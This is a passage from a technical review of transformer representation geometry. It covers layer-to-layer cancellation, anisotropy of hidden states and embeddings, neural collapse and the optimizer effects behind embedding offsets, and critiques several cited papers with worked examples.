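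Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found such a case in a model with four layers. To see how much of a component's output $b$ is still present in a later state $a$, they calculated

$$\frac{a\cdot b}{\|b\|^2},$$

which is 1 if the output is fully present. For one head in the first layer, the ratio stayed close to 1 until the third layer's attention sublayer, where it dropped to 0.12. Six of that sublayer's eight heads together removed about 91% of the earlier head's output. When Janiak and colleagues hid this output from the vectors that the six heads move, the ratio stayed at 0.91. The six heads were thus reacting to the earlier one.

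Such cancellation can make direct logit attribution misleading. By this method, the first-layer head appeared to favour "bottom" over "top" in a sentence about a cupboard. But its apparent contribution hardly changed when Janiak and colleagues replaced the head's input with unrelated text, so the head could not have been using the sentence. The later heads were largely cancelling this contribution.

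*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* reports a much more widespread pattern, based on comparing what adjacent layers add on about 100,000 tokens. The average cosine between adjacent contributions is around −0.2, and some pairs of layers go as low as −0.4. Layers further apart mostly add perpendicular or similar vectors. The cosines for individual tokens form two groups, a larger one centred near −0.2 and a smaller one near +0.1. A cosine counts as a correction if it is below −0.1, the low point between the two groups. Corrections are most pronounced in the first two-thirds of the layers.

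If two adjacent contributions are equally long and have a cosine of −0.2, the second cancels a fifth of the first. This is an average, and a layer can cancel some directions while strengthening others. The study linearized each layer around its actual input and examined its response along the fifty directions in which the previous layer's contribution was strongest, which together held at least 15% of that contribution's variance. The layer's response factors clustered around −1, which cancels a direction completely, and 0.5, which strengthens it by half.

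A shared cause could also produce negative cosines, so *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* intervenes by scaling the previous layer's contribution between zero and twice its normal size and measuring the next layer's response. As the contribution grows, the next layer's output points more strongly against it, and the cosine changes almost linearly. When the contribution is removed, the next layer can add some of it back. The layers are clearly not independent, although the next layer's response is close to linear along this one direction.

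Correction appears in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2 but not in GPT-2 or Phi. In OLMo 7B, it was absent after 5% of training and had begun to appear by 21%. The architecture therefore does not make correction inevitable, and results from GPT-2, which many of the older studies used, may be a poor guide to how layers interact in newer models.

### The same sum with different geometry

Even models with identical architectures can use the sum differently. Mickus and Vázquez studied this in translation models by measuring the terms of two exact decompositions throughout training. The first splits the decoder's output vectors into five terms by sublayer type. The second splits them into the parts that come from the source sentence, the words translated so far, and the biases, using Oh and Schuler's tangent lines for the feed-forward sublayers.

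Mickus and Vázquez trained three Russian-to-English models that differ only in their random seeds, and one model each on Slavic, Indo-European and more broadly multilingual data. They measured each term's length relative to the total and its cosine with the total, and averaged both over 19,425 test sentences.

Changes in these measures often accompanied changes in translation quality, but not consistently. For the bias term's cosine in the sublayer decomposition, the correlation was over four times as strong in one Russian model as in another. Correlations were often much weaker for individual sentences. The two decompositions could also lead to opposite conclusions. When Mickus and Vázquez divided by sublayer, the cosine of the term for the words translated so far was among the best indicators of quality for one Russian model and a poor one for the Indo-European model. The order reversed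 when they divided by origin.

They then compared how the measures developed over training. The three Russian models should resemble each other more than they resemble models trained on other data, but a statistical test confirmed this for only half of the measures, all from the sublayer decomposition. Differences between seeds were often as large as differences between training sets. But three seeds provide only three pairs to compare, so the test could easily have missed a real resemblance.

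## Whether training makes the final layer anisotropic

Anisotropy can only spread from the output if the output is anisotropic. Mickus and colleagues expect it to be, because a linear classifier works best when points with the same label sit close together. An older argument for a similar conclusion is based on the softmax and the rarity of most words. The first argument is about how evenly the variance of the final hidden states is spread, while the older one is about the offset shared by the output word vectors, which are the columns of $W_U$.

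### The argument from clusters

A point's silhouette score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, where $a$ is its average distance to its own group and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other group. The score approaches 1 when clusters are tight and far apart. Mickus and colleagues turn this into a sum over all pairs of points,

$$O_S = \sum_{x,y} s_{xy}\,|x-y|^2 ,$$

where $s_{xy}$ is −1 if $x$ and $y$ have the same label and +1 if they don't. They then argue that raising IsoScore means raising

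$$O_I = \sum_{x,y} |x-y|^2 ,$$

in which every pair counts positively. Two points with the same label should therefore be close together for $O_S$ and far apart for $O_I$. They conclude that no arrangement can maximize both unless every point has a label of its own.

The link to classification comes from the dot product. A linear classifier scores a point $x$ against the vector $c$ of each label, and

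$$x\cdot c = \tfrac12\big(|x|^2 + |c|^2 - |x-c|^2\big).$$

Training can raise the score of the right label by lengthening either vector or by bringing the two closer. Mickus and colleagues add up the scores of the right labels, subtract those of the wrong ones, and infer that at the optimum all points with the same label coincide. By this argument, classification produces clusters, which in turn cause anisotropy.

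To test it, Mickus and colleagues optimized existing vectors for four classification tasks. Two tasks used sentence vectors from SBERT, a model trained to compare sentences. The other two used word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. During each run of 1,000 updates, they calculated both scores on the same points they were optimizing.

| Task | Vectors | Items | Correlation of IsoScore and silhouette |
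|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative film review | SBERT | 10,662 | −0.808 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | SBERT, in pairs | 9,842 | −0.878 |
| Part of speech | word2vec | 11,462 | −0.947 |
| Broad category of meaning | word2vec | 2,275 | −0.978 |

Silhouette scores rose and IsoScore fell in all four tasks. The same happened with eight tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests, for three SBERT models and 250 updates each. The correlations there were all below −0.838.

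The size of these correlations means little, because each one compares two quantities over the steps of training, and any two quantities that move steadily in opposite directions will correlate strongly. The direction of change is better evidence, and it was the same in every setup. But all the tasks have far fewer labels than the vectors have dimensions, which is the case where the argument works.

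### The missing denominator

IsoScore depends on the cosine between the vector of variances and a vector of ones, which is

$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}} .$$

Up to a constant factor, $O_I$ is the numerator. Mickus and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that they ignore the denominator. This matters a great deal, because without the denominator nothing in the formula registers unevenness, and $O_I$ measures only how large the cloud is. Even the two simplified objectives don't really conflict, since

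$$O_S = O_I - 2\sum_{\text{same label}} |x-y|^2 .$$

If $O_I$ stays fixed, shrinking every cluster to a point brings $O_S$ to its maximum.

A worked example (not from the paper) shows that changing the number of clusters can greatly change IsoScore while barely affecting the silhouette score. Four round clusters centered at $(\pm1, \pm1)$, each with its own label and a standard deviation of 0.1 in both coordinates, have an average silhouette score of about 0.91. The variance is 1.01 in both dimensions and the coordinates are uncorrelated, so IsoScore is exactly 1. Removing two diagonally opposite clusters raises the silhouette score slightly, to 0.94, but leaves almost all the variance along one diagonal, so IsoScore drops to 0.01.

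Because $k$ labels that have each shrunk to a point span at most $k-1$ dimensions, the formula for IsoScore gives a ceiling of

$$\mathrm{IsoScore} \le \frac{k-2}{d-1} \qquad (2 \le k \le d+1).$$

The SBERT vectors for the film reviews have 384 dimensions. The ceiling is 0 with two labels, 0.003 with three, 0.26 with 100, and 1 with 385. So tight clusters force uneven variance when there are no more labels than dimensions, and the effect is severe with only two or three labels. A language model's vocabulary is large enough to avoid this constraint.

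The step from classification to clusters has a problem too, because the formula subtracts the scores of all wrong labels with equal weight. Suppose all vectors have length 1, the $k$ labels are equally common, and there are enough dimensions to spread the label vectors evenly. If every point sits on its own label's vector, the right label scores 1 and the wrong ones add up to −1, so the total is $1 - (-1) = 2$. If instead all the label vectors are in one place and all the points are directly opposite, every label scores −1 and the total for each point is $-1 + (k-1) = k-2$. With more than four labels, the second arrangement gives a higher total than the first, although the labels' scores are identical and so can't be used to distinguish them.

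Cross-entropy, the loss used to train most classifiers, weights each wrong label by the probability the model gives it, so it does not reward the second arrangement. The formula is therefore a poor guide to training with many labels. Mickus and colleagues describe their framework as "not thorough" and leave out a formal proof of this step. In an appendix, they also apply the argument to triplet loss, which trains on distances directly, but concede that the argument does not show that such training leads to anisotropy.

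### Neural collapse with more words than dimensions

Research on neural collapse has studied the same question. In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho reported that when image classifiers are trained well past the point of zero training errors, the final-layer hidden states of each class converge to their mean. The class means, measured from their common centre, become equally long and equally far apart, so they form the corners of a regular simplex (a triangle in two dimensions, a tetrahedron in three). The classifier's weight vectors line up with the class means.

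Classification drives each label's representations toward one point, as Mickus and colleagues say, at least under these conditions. But these points form a simplex, which has equal variance in every dimension it spans. With $d+1$ classes in $d$ dimensions, complete collapse therefore gives an IsoScore of 1.

Much of the theory treats the final hidden states as free variables and leaves out the network that produces them. *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (2026) defends this on the grounds that networks have far more parameters than they need. Mickus and colleagues also treated these states as free variables in their experiments, so results from this theory are directly relevant to their argument.

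A simplex is impossible once there are more than $d+1$ classes. *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* reports that collapse still occurs beyond that limit but produces other geometric figures. (An orthoplex has a corner at each end of every axis, like the earlier example of 200 clusters with an IsoScore of 1.) *Generalizing and Decoupling Neural Collapse via Hyperspherical Uniformity Gap* (2023) proposes that class means then become equally spaced on a sphere. *A Study of Neural Collapse Phenomenon* (2023) cites a proof by Lu and Steinerberger that class means spread uniformly over the sphere as the number of classes goes to infinity. *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2023) proves a related result, that the smallest margin between any class and the rest is as large as possible. A uniform spread over a sphere is isotropic under both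 definitions, direction and variance, so in the ideal case with many classes, theory predicts the opposite of what Mickus and colleagues expect.

Language models are far from the ideal case. Some words are thousands of times more common than others, and training usually stops after a few passes through the data. The same context can also be followed by different words. *Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) gives an example from TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories. Over half of its sequences begin with "Once upon a time", but a comma follows in only three-quarters of those. A model cannot separate identical hidden states into two classes, so complete collapse is impossible.

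To see how far collapse goes anyway, Wu and Papyan trained 230 small transformers on TinyStories. The models had to choose among 29,233 tokens and had hidden states of 64 to 1,024 dimensions. A class consisted of all the contexts that a given token follows. Wu and Papyan found that:

- Hidden states of the same class moved closer together, relative to the distance between classes, as models grew and trained for longer. Width helped more than depth.
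- The average cosine between centred class means fell to about 0.001. Its variation between pairs of classes rose with scale, however, so some pairs remained much more similar than others.
- Class means became more uniformly spread over a sphere, and this was more consistent than any trend toward a simplex.
- Class means did not line up with the output word vectors.

More uniform spread was also correlated with better predictions. Among 21 copies of one model that differed only in how the data were shuffled, differences in uniformity accounted for 49% of the variation in validation loss.

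These results count against the claim that better clusters bring more uneven variance, but they do not show that the final hidden states are isotropic. Wu and Papyan subtract the centre of the class means before calculating angles, which removes the common offset. A cosine of 0.001 after centring could have been 0.9 before it. They also weight each token's class mean equally, although common tokens appear far more often than rare ones in a layer's hidden states.

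The second difference, unequal word frequency, can have a large effect. Suppose that hidden states with 768 dimensions have fully collapsed to their class means, that all class means are equally far from the centre, and that the next word is "the" 6% of the time. The states that precede "the" then contribute 6% of the total variance, all along one direction, whereas an even spread would put 0.13% in each direction. This keeps IsoScore below about 0.28, however well the other classes are spread. A network could avoid this by placing the class means of common words nearer the centre, but Wu and Papyan found that class means became more equal in length with scale. Word frequency may therefore make a language model's output uneven even though the number of clusters does not.

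### The shared push on output word vectors

Word frequency is also central to the softmax argument. Let $h$ be the final hidden state, $w_i$ the output vector of word $i$, $p_i$ the probability that the model gives it, and $t$ the word that actually comes next. A step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the output vectors by

$$\Delta w_t = \eta\,(1-p_t)\,h, \qquad \Delta w_i = -\eta\,p_i\,h \quad (i \ne t).$$

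Each training step moves the correct word's vector toward the hidden state and all the others in the opposite direction. A rare word is almost never the correct one, so nearly every step pushes its vector away from the current hidden state.

Gao, He and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, consider a word that never occurs in the training data. If some direction has a negative dot product with every hidden state, the loss keeps falling as the word's vector moves indefinitely in that direction. Such a direction exists exactly when no weighted average of the hidden states, with positive weights, equals zero. Rare words have almost the same loss as absent ones, so under mild conditions the vectors that minimize the two losses are close to each other.

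Layer normalization nearly always meets the condition. Its output is $h = \gamma \odot z + \beta$, where the entries of $z$ add up to zero. Dividing each coordinate by its scale and adding up gives

$$\sum_k \frac{h_k}{\gamma_k} = \sum_k \frac{\beta_k}{\gamma_k},$$

which is the same number for every token. Unless that number happens to be exactly zero, all hidden states lie on one side of a plane through the origin. The normalization in Llama 2 does not guarantee this, because it neither subtracts the mean nor adds a shift.

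Gao and colleagues found that nearly all pairs of word vectors had a positive cosine in a transformer trained for English-to-German translation with tied embeddings. They also trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits, and its ten class vectors were spread around the origin, so training a classifier does not by itself produce a shared direction. When they added a penalty on the cosines between word vectors, the translation model's vectors spread out and its BLEU score rose from 27.3 to 28.4. Good predictions therefore did not require the word vectors to be crowded together.

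Gao and colleagues describe the word vectors as lying in a narrow cone. Biś, Podkorytov and Liu (2021) disagree in *Too Much in Common*, arguing that the vectors drift together because each training step pushes all but one of them in the same direction, and that a simple transformation restores isotropy. The anisotropy would then be a common offset, like that of Cloud A.

The shared push does not explain the drift on its own, as Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, point out. The pushes in the formula above add up to zero, because the probabilities add up to one:

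$$\sum_i \Delta w_i = \eta\Big(1 - \sum_i p_i\Big)h = 0 .$$

Suppose a model assigns three words probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first is correct. Its vector moves by $0.3\,\eta h$, and the other two move by $-0.2\,\eta h$ and $-0.1\,\eta h$. These changes sum to zero, so the mean of the vectors doesn't change. Plain gradient descent therefore can't create a common offset, no matter how rare most words are.

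Most language models train with Adam, an optimizer that divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of its usual gradient size. This enlarges the steps of rare words relative to those of common ones. On Adam's first step, all changes have the same size. In the example, one vector moves toward the hidden state and two move away, so the mean moves away too.

Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk tested this with a variant of Adam that uses one shared estimate for all word vectors. They trained GPT-2-style models with 125 to 760 million parameters, three times for each of nine combinations of model and dataset size. With ordinary Adam, the norm of the mean word vector was 63% to 82% of the vectors' average norm. With the shared estimate, it was 1% to 3%, and the loss was usually slightly lower. This is strong evidence that the optimizer causes the offset in output word vectors, at least in small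 models.

It is less clear what any of this implies for the final hidden states, which the conjecture is about. The loss moves a hidden state in the direction

$$w_t - \sum_i p_i w_i .$$

Adding the same vector to every output word vector $w_i$ does not push the hidden states in any direction, because the probabilities sum to one and the added vector cancels in the gradient. Gao and colleagues assume that the hidden states lie on one side of a plane and derive a consequence for the word vectors, so their argument can't explain why the hidden states are anisotropic.

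Some evidence suggests that the treatment of rare words affects hidden states in another way. *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing* (2024) changes the loss so that each word's training signal also reaches words with a similar grammatical role. This lowered the mean cosine similarity between hidden states in a small eight-layer RoBERTa model. However, the study averages over all layers, so the effect may not have started at the output.

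### The large Pythia models

Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, studied Pythia, a family of untied models with published checkpoints from throughout training. In Pythia-6.9B, the mean cosine similarity between hidden states after the final layer normalization was 0.14. Pythia was trained, like most language models, on next-word prediction with cross-entropy, so this training does not always produce a large common offset at the output.

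The final normalization helps to keep the offset small. In the Pythia models with at least 410 million parameters, its shift $\beta$ is short, both in absolute terms and relative to its scale $\gamma$. If the normalized vectors $z$ were spread evenly, the offset would be $\beta$ and the total variance about $|\gamma|^2$, so that

$$\text{mean cosine} \approx \frac{|\beta|^2}{|\beta|^2+|\gamma|^2} .$$

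A value of 0.14 would correspond to a shift about 0.4 times as long as the scale. Gao and colleagues' condition, that all the hidden states lie on one side of a plane, can still hold in such a model, but the shared push is weak if the states are close to the plane compared with their length.

Machina and Mercer also examined 21 checkpoints from training and found no steady drift toward anisotropy. In the 410-million-parameter model, the mean cosine at the last layer fell for the first two-thirds of training, then rose and fell again. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, it rose sharply during the middle third and slowly afterwards. That model's output word vectors lost isotropy right after initialization, regained some, and then became almost completely anisotropic.

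Machina and Mercer suggest that the pushes on word vectors largely cancel as long as hidden states point in many directions, but reinforce each other once the hidden states share a direction, so the effect compounds. They can't explain what starts this. They find that the smallest model's performance on other tasks declined along with its isotropy during training, while the larger models showed no clear relationship.

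Their evidence about the output word vectors is weaker than it looks. They use a score from earlier work,

$$I(W) = \frac{\min_c Z(c)}{\max_c Z(c)}, \qquad Z(c) = \sum_i e^{\,c\cdot w_i},$$

where $c$ runs over the eigenvectors of $W^\top W$. It was between 0.73 and 0.82 for the larger Pythia models, compared with at most 0.52 in previous studies. But this score depends on the length of the vectors as well as their directions. If every word had the same vector of length 0.1, the mean cosine would be 1, the most anisotropic value possible, and the score would still be $e^{-0.1}$, or 0.90.

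Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk's results show that this is a practical problem. For all nine of their combinations with ordinary Adam, the score is within 0.03 of $e^{-|\mu|}$, where $|\mu|$ is the length of the mean word vector. If the same holds for the larger Pythia models, their mean vectors have lengths of about 0.2 to 0.3. Whether that offset is large depends on the length of the individual word vectors, which the score does not measure. The mean cosine of the hidden states does not have this defect, but it measures only the common offset. Machina and Mercer did not report IsoScore or any other measure of how evenly the variance is spread, so Pythia's final hidden states could still be anisotropic in the sense that Mickus and colleagues measured.

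The reason for Pythia's low mean cosine is also uncertain. Machina and Mercer suspect that untied embeddings are responsible, but the two smallest Pythia models are also untied and are the least isotropic of all the models they tested. GPT-NeoX-20B is untied and closely resembles Pythia in architecture and data, yet its output word vectors scored clearly lower. Machina and Mercer also mention another untied model that lacks a final layer normalization and is less isotropic than Pythia. They call for an experiment that changes only whether the embeddings are tied.

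Pythia-6.9B is also a problem for the conjecture. Its mean cosine is much higher in the middle layers than at the output and drops sharply in the last layer. A small offset in the last layer is unlikely to cause a large one in the layers below it.

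## Whether anisotropy at the top must reach lower layers

The only reason Mickus and colleagues give for expecting anisotropy in a transformer's lower layers is that its structure is mostly additive. Even if the final hidden states are anisotropic, additivity does not show that the lower layers are too, because different terms can add up to the same total. The inference needs an extra premise. Several are available, but they differ in how far down the network they apply and which kind of anisotropy they concern.

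### Offsets add, variances interact

In a pre-norm model, a layer's common offset is the sum of the average outputs of the components below it, so an offset at the top requires at least one component with a non-zero average output. That component could be at any depth.

Variance follows a more complicated rule. For two vectors $u$ and $v$ that both vary from token to token,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(u+v) = \mathrm{Cov}(u) + \mathrm{Cov}(v) + \mathrm{Cov}(u,v) + \mathrm{Cov}(v,u).$$

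The last two terms depend on how $u$ and $v$ vary together, and they can be as large as the first two. Suppose a hidden state is $u = (a, b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are independent with variance 1, and the next sublayer adds $v = (a, -b)$. Both vectors have an IsoScore of 1, but their sum, $(2a, 0)$, lies on a line and has an IsoScore of 0. A single addition can therefore make an isotropic layer completely anisotropic. The reverse is also possible, since $(a, 0)$ and $(0, b)$ each lie on a line but their sum is isotropic.

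### Three networks with the same output

Offsets allow just as much freedom. For example, three networks could each have 12 layers and share the same embeddings, with a mean of zero and a total variance of 100. Each layer adds only a constant vector, so the variance stays at 100 throughout. All three end with the same offset of norm 30.

| How the network builds its offset | Mean cosine, layers 1–11 | Mean cosine, layer 12 |
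|---|---|---|
| Adds all of it in layer 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Adds all of it in layer 12 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Adds an offset of norm 60 in layer 1 and removes half in layer 12 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

These networks would be useless as language models because no layer uses the context. But they all produce the same final hidden state for each token, and therefore the same predictions and losses. The output and additivity alone therefore cannot determine how anisotropic the lower layers are. The third network's pattern also occurs in a real model, Pythia-6.9B, where the mean cosine is lower at the output than in the layers before it.

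*Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* reports that the hidden states of ResNet-50, an image classifier with residual connections, become more and more isotropic in deeper layers. This is a practical reason not to rely on additivity. The comparison with transformers is imperfect, because ResNet-50 sets negative values to zero after each addition, which by itself tends to produce an offset.

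### If the upper layers add little

If a layer changes its input only a little, the representations before and after it must be similar. In particular, a layer that adds vectors of norm at most $r$ can shift the common offset by at most $r$, because the shift is the average of the added vectors, and an average is never longer than the longest vector in it.

In the three-network example, a final hidden state has a typical norm of $\sqrt{1000}$, or about 31.6. If every layer added at most a tenth of that, the offset would be at least 26.8 one layer below the top and 23.7 two layers below. Ten layers below, no offset would be guaranteed. Small updates can therefore spread anisotropy to the layers near the output, in the loose sense that those layers look alike, but they don't guarantee anisotropy at the bottom of a deep network.

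Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, measured how similar adjacent layers are in Pythia language models. They subtracted each layer's mean, then averaged the cosine between a token's hidden states at adjacent layers over 10 million tokens. The similarity was higher in larger models. Because they subtracted the means, this result concerns the deviations around them and suggests that adjacent layers in large models have clouds of hidden states with similar shapes.

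The last few layers of Llama 3.1 70B add more than those just below them, so the limit is loosest where the conjecture most depends on it. Anisotropy could arise in those last layers without also appearing lower down. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* measured these contributions on only ten school-level maths problems, although it reports similar patterns in other Llama and Qwen models.

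Similarity between layers also doesn't show which layer influenced the other. If two adjacent layers are equally anisotropic, the cause could lie in the lower one, the upper one, or something that affects both.

### The gradient along the residual path

Training provides a more literal way for the output to influence lower layers. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the final hidden state $h_L$. Since $h_L$ equals $h_l$ plus everything that later sublayers add, the gradient at layer $l$ is

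$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial h_l} = g + \sum_{k=l}^{L-1} \left(\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial h_l}\right)^{\!\top} g .$$

The first term is the same at every layer because the residual connection passes it down unchanged. The other terms represent how $h_l$ affects what later sublayers compute. If a larger common offset at the output would reduce the loss, the first term pushes the output bias of every layer in the same direction and by the same amount. With plain gradient descent and no other terms, all layers would learn equal shares of the offset.

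Suppose 12 layers each learn a twelfth of an offset of norm 30 while the variance stays at 100. The offset at layer $l$ then has norm $2.5\,l$, so

$$\text{mean cosine} \approx \frac{6.25\,l^2}{6.25\,l^2 + 100}.$$

This gives about 0.06 at layer 1 and 0.5 at layer 4. The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as the following variations show.

| Assumptions | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 |
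|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares of the offset, constant variance | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Larger shares in lower layers, constant variance | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Equal shares of the offset, variance growing in equal steps | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

In the second row, the shares decline in the ratio 12 to 11 to 10 and so on, down to 1 in the last layer. We consider this case because *Multi-Gate Residuals* (2026) reports that gradients in pre-norm models are disproportionately large in the lower layers and weaken progressively in the higher ones. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that rapid growth of the stream makes gradients decay in the earlier layers. The direct term is the same in every layer, so any unevenness must come from the indirect terms, which can differ between models. With Adam, uneven gradients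 also need not produce equally uneven shares.

The third row assumes that each layer adds an equal amount of independent variance, starting from nothing. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) uses a similar model to explain why hidden states grow. If $L$ layers each add an independent random vector of length 1, the expected squared length of the sum is $L$, so its typical length is $\sqrt L$. Offsets in a common direction, however, add up to a length proportional to $L$. The shared part of the hidden states therefore grows faster than the part that differs between tokens, and the mean cosine rises with depth even though every layer adds the same offset and the same amount of variance.

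All three variations predict a steady rise toward the output. Equal pushes from the output can't explain a peak in the middle, as in Pythia-6.9B, which would require upper layers to shrink the offset or add variance faster than they add offset.

The gradient argument also assumes that the loss favours a common offset. Leaving aside the final normalization, the average push on the final hidden states over a whole text is

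$$\sum_i (q_i - \bar p_i)\, w_i ,$$

where $w_i$ is the output vector of word $i$, $q_i$ its frequency in the text and $\bar p_i$ the average probability that the model gives it. The average push is zero once the model predicts every word as often as it occurs. Word frequencies are among the easiest things for a language model to learn, so most of the common push should happen early in training. After that, gradients can still change individual hidden states, but they no longer drive all of them in one direction.

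Uneven variance, the kind of anisotropy that Mickus and colleagues measured, is harder to spread through the residual path than a common offset. In the argument from clusters, hidden states gather around the words they predict, so each token needs a different shift. A bias can't provide this because it adds the same vector to every token. A lower layer can provide it only if it already has the information that separates one prediction from another. After "The capital of France is", the final hidden state has to favour "Paris", but the first layer has had only one round of attention to combine "capital" and "France". The gradient reaches that layer in full, but the layer may not be able to compute the shift it needs.

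### What tied embeddings pass to the bottom

The shared matrix of a tied model is the most direct link between the top and bottom of the network, and it can contain a substantial offset. In models with 1.3 and 2.6 billion parameters that Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained with ordinary Adam, the length of the mean word vector was 40 to 45% of the average length of the word vectors. If the word vectors had similar lengths, the mean cosine between them would be about 0.16 to 0.20. The highest ratio in their smaller models, 82%, would correspond to a mean cosine of about 0.67. These figures weight every vocabulary entry equally, but common words dominate the hidden states of real text, so the offset at layer 0 could be larger or smaller.

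When all word vectors shared one step-size estimate, the ratio in the larger models fell to between 3% and 14%. The remaining offset was larger in runs with more data. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect that tying causes this offset, because their derivation covers only gradients from the output side, but they did not test that explanation.

Lopardo and colleagues trained a tied OLMo-1B model from scratch and measured how much the input and output each contributed to the shared matrix's gradients. During the first 1,000 steps, the output accounted for about 70% of the total gradient norm. In an untied OLMo-1B model, the output vectors had an average cosine of 0.56 with their initial values after 20,000 steps, compared with 0.87 for the input vectors. So without tying, the vectors that enter the first layer stay fairly close to their random starting point for a long time.

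To test whether the larger output gradients cause the shared matrix to resemble an output matrix, Lopardo and colleagues multiplied the input gradients by five. After 10,000 steps, they compared the tied matrices with those of the untied model.

| Tied model | Cosine with untied input matrix | Cosine with untied output matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Normal gradients | 0.216 | 0.384 |
| Input gradients × 5 | 0.222 | 0.369 |

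They treat this as causal evidence, and the changes go in the predicted direction, but they are very small and each setting had only one training run. If the input side normally provides 30% of the gradient norm, multiplying its gradient by five should raise its share to about 68%. Yet the matrix still resembled the output matrix far more than the input matrix. The relative size of the gradients therefore seems to explain only a small part of the resemblance. Another likely cause is that only the output side updates every row of the matrix at each step.

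Tying the input and output embeddings doesn't make the lower layers more like the top. Lopardo and colleagues used the tuned lens to measure how far each layer's predictions were from the model's final ones. At the input layer, the gap was about 9.2 bits in the tied OLMo-1B model and 7.0 in the untied one, and it narrowed only gradually over the early layers. The hidden states at the bottom of a tied model can therefore be less compatible with the output than those of an untied model, even though the two ends of the tied model share a matrix.

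The shared matrix carries the anisotropy of the output word vectors, but the conjecture starts from the anisotropy of the final hidden states, and the two can differ. Many large models don't tie their embeddings, so they lack this route.

### Whether regularization spreads the work

Weight decay, a standard part of training, continually shrinks a model's parameters, which amounts to penalising their squared size. If it applied to all biases, the penalty would be lower when many layers share an offset equally than in any of the three networks with identical outputs. A single bias that supplies an offset of norm 30 has a squared norm of $30^2 = 900$, while twelve equal biases that add up to the same offset have a total of $12 \times 2.5^2 = 75$. The network that adds 60 and later removes 30 has a total of $60^2 + 30^2 = 4500$.

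In practice, the preference may be much weaker. Training code often exempts biases and normalization parameters from weight decay. A sublayer can also produce a large output from small weights if the learned scale $\gamma$ at its input is large. *Learning in Compact Spaces* gives a large $\gamma$ as the likely source of the large outputs in upper layers, since the weights themselves are regularized.

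Weight decay can favour concentration in the network as a whole, even though its penalty is lowest for an even division among biases. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) attributes the growth of massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates of a few tokens' hidden states, to weight decay.

There is better evidence that models spread their computation over the available layers. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* fitted linear maps from each layer of a small Qwen model to each layer of a deeper, independently trained one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the deeper model performs much the same computation in smaller steps. This makes gradual change from layer to layer more plausible, but the study did not examine whether the common offset also builds up gradually.

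### From the bottom up

Residual connections also carry vectors from lower layers to higher ones, so anisotropy at the output might start in those lower layers. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* builds a theory of this kind. It assumes that the vectors around a given word lie near a smooth, curved, low-dimensional surface. A small step of length $t$ from the word's central position then has two parts. The tangent part runs along the flat plane that touches the surface there and is about $t$ long. The normal part comes from the surface's curvature and has a length on the order of $t^2$, so it is much shorter when $t$ is small.

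According to the theory, common words stay closest to their centres. To check this, the study compared word embeddings from different stages of training. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, the logarithm of a word's frequency correlated at about −0.5 with the word's average distance from its centre. The correlation was −0.2 in the smaller of two EuroBERT models and +0.1 in the larger.

The argument continues in three steps:

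1. The gradient for a linear layer is the product of the error signal at its output and the vector at its input. Short normal parts therefore produce small gradients, and the layer learns to respond mainly to tangent directions.
2. Attention scores multiply two hidden states together, which makes the normal parts matter even less.
3. Early in training, sublayers add small vectors that point mostly along tangent directions. The residual connection copies both parts of the hidden state, but only the tangent part gets longer, and this repeats at every layer.

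If each of 12 layers lengthened the tangent part by 5%, the tangent part would be about 1.8 times as long at the top, and its variance would be 3.2 times as large. So a small bias in each layer could produce considerable anisotropy.

The third step has a gap. For a layer that computes $Wx$, a training step changes $W$ by a multiple of $\delta x^\top$, where $\delta$ is the error signal. The input $x$ determines which directions the layer becomes sensitive to, and $\delta$ determines the directions in which its output moves. The geometric argument concerns only $x$, so a layer could respond mainly to tangent directions and still add vectors that point in other directions. The hidden states would become more tangent-aligned only if the error signals were also biased toward tangent directions, which the derivation does not establish.

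The study tested its account on ten models, using checkpoints from the first and last 30% of training. For each layer and each chosen token, it used the main directions in which the early hidden states varied as a stand-in for the tangent plane. It compared the gradient's energy (its squared size) per dimension in this plane with its energy per dimension in the same number of perpendicular directions. In a second test, it removed the gradient's component in the plane and recorded the percentage increase in a close variant of IsoScore.

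| Model and position | Energy ratio, early | Energy ratio, late | Isotropy gain, early | Isotropy gain, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B, output of first layer | 1,200 | 565 | 104% | 92% |
| OLMo-1B, input of last layer | 66 | 27 | 11% | 1.6% |
| EuroBERT-610m, output of first layer | 69 | 256 | 3.0% | 12% |
| EuroBERT-610m, input of last layer | 21 | 1.6 | 23% | 1.1% |

Gradients were strongly concentrated in the chosen plane, usually more so early in training than late, though the first layer of EuroBERT-610m was an exception. Effects tended to be strongest in early and middle layers. The study concludes that anisotropy forms mainly early in training and that later, smaller updates preserve it.

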